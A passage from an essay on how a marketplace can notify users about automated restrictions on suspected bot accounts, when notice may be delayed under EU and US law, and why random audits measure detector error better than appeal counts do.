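A platform can give reasons without teaching evasion by asking what a fraudster would do with each detail. If the marketplace tells him he exceeded ten messages an hour, he can send fewer, which is what the rule is for. If it tells him his pointer jumped from one button to the next, he can fake the movement and continue the fraud.

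The marketplace can therefore explain its rules openly while limiting what it reveals about its signals. For the camera account, it could write: "On May 3 we limited you to two messages an hour. Our software classified 35 messages sent between 2 and 3 p.m. as automated because of their speed and similarity. Our terms require automated accounts to register. No person has reviewed this decision." It would also explain how to register the agent and how to appeal. It could leave out the detector's exact threshold, the weight of each signal and the names of sellers who complained.

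That is probably enough for Article 17, which requires only as much precision as is reasonably possible in the circumstances. The GDPR may require somewhat more when software alone makes a significant decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that a person can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to her data. Handing over a formula doesn't satisfy this. If the company claims a trade secret, it must submit the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much she may see.

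The same arrangement would work for appeals in general. An independent reviewer could examine the full evidence in confidence and tell the user whether it supports the decision. The user would have to trust the reviewer, but not the platform that accused her.

### When notice can wait

The earlier proposal to hold a suspicious account's messages for a day and explain afterwards is hard to reconcile with Article 17. The statement is due by the day the restriction begins, and Leerssen finds only limited exceptions, for misleading commercial content and for law enforcement. In the EU, a marketplace that suspects ordinary fraud should therefore tell the account holder about the hold at once, but it can keep its detection signals private while it investigates.

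Where the law leaves more freedom, as in most of the United States, a short delay in giving notice is defensible if immediate notice would defeat a specific purpose. The marketplace might need six hours to warn sellers who are about to post cameras to a fraudster, or to find his other accounts before he empties them. The risk that he might learn from the notice isn't specific enough to justify a delay, because it applies to every account indefinitely.

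Somebody outside the investigating team should approve any delay in notifying the user, and the system should send the notice automatically when the delay ends. Otherwise a busy investigator will forget to send it, and a six-hour hold will become a permanent shadowban. The appeal period should start when the notice is sent, so that the delay doesn't shorten the user's time to appeal.

### Appeals undercount mistakes

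A platform that measures its accuracy by successful appeals misses the errors that nobody appeals. The marketplace's automation detector flagged 104,000 accounts, of which 9,000, or 8.7%, belonged to people. If one in ten of those people appeals and every such appeal succeeds, the marketplace counts 900 mistakes and reports an error rate of 0.9%.

| Share of wrongly flagged people who appeal | Successful appeals | Apparent error rate |
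|---|---|---|
| None, because the measure is secret | 0 | 0% |
| 1% | 90 | 0.1% |
| 10% | 900 | 0.9% |
| 50% | 4,500 | 4.3% |
| All | 9,000 | 8.7% |

The detector is equally accurate in every row, but the easier a marketplace made its appeal form to find and use, the worse it would seem to perform.

The success rate of appeals is also a poor measure of the share of flags that were wrong, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. If 600 owners of agents also appeal and lose, the marketplace reverses 900 of 1,500 decisions, or 60%, even though fewer than 60% of its flags may have been wrong.

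Published figures have the same limits. YouTube removed about 11.4 million videos between April and June 2020, when the pandemic made it rely on software more than usual. Uploaders appealed about 325,000 of the removals, and YouTube restored about 160,000 videos, roughly half of those appealed but only 1.4% of those removed. The true error rate could be well above 1.4%, because most removals were never appealed.

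The European Commission has reported that independent dispute bodies overturned platforms' decisions in 52% of the cases they closed about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025. Those cases came from users persistent enough to seek an outside ruling. Meta estimated in January 2025 that one or two in every ten of its removals, disputed or not, might have been mistakes.

These figures show that error rates of 10% or more are plausible at a large platform, and that appeals alone would not have revealed them. However, none of the figures is about accounts accused of being agents.

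### Audit a random sample

A better method is to choose flagged accounts at random and investigate each one, whether or not its owner has complained. Suppose the marketplace audits 400 of its 104,000 flagged accounts and finds that 36 belong to people. Its estimate is 36 / 400, or 9%. The usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.09 × 0.91 / 400) ≈ 0.028,

or 2.8 percentage points. The true rate probably lies between about 6% and 12%, which includes the actual 8.7% and clearly excludes the 0.9% that appeals suggested. At half an hour per account, the audit would take 200 hours. Halving the margin would require four times as many accounts.

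The formula accounts only for sampling error, but auditors make mistakes too. If they recognised 90% of the people in the sample but mistook 5% of the agents for people, they would report an error rate of about 12% on average instead of 8.7%. They should use evidence that the detector didn't, such as the owner's explanation of the messages. Two auditors can judge each case separately, and mixing in some unflagged accounts will stop them from assuming that every account they review belongs to an agent.

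The marketplace also has to state which mistake it is counting. The 36 errors are people classed as agents. If the marketplace had restricted all 400 accounts as abusive, about 327 of the restrictions would be mistakes. If it reported only the 36, it would badly mislead anyone whose delegated agent it had restricted as abusive.

A sample of 400 gives little information about error rates in small groups. If 2% of flagged accounts connect through university or library networks, the sample will contain about eight of them. Even if the auditors found no mistakes among those eight, the true error rate for that group could be as high as 31%. The marketplace would have to draw a separate, larger sample of flagged accounts from those networks.

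Missed abuse is harder to count because it is rare among the accounts the detector did not flag. The marketplace has 896,000 such accounts, of which 1,000 belong to abusive agents. A random audit of 400 would have about a 64% chance of finding no abusive accounts.

Auditing accounts that other users have complained about is more efficient. Suppose 10,000 unflagged accounts have drawn complaints, and auditors find 60 abusive agents in a random 1,000 of them. That suggests about 600 in the whole group. If the auditors then check 1,000 of the remaining 886,000 accounts and find no abuse, the rate there could still be as high as 0.3%, or about 2,700 more abusive agents. The marketplace could then report that its detector had missed at least several hundred abusive agents and perhaps more than 3,000.
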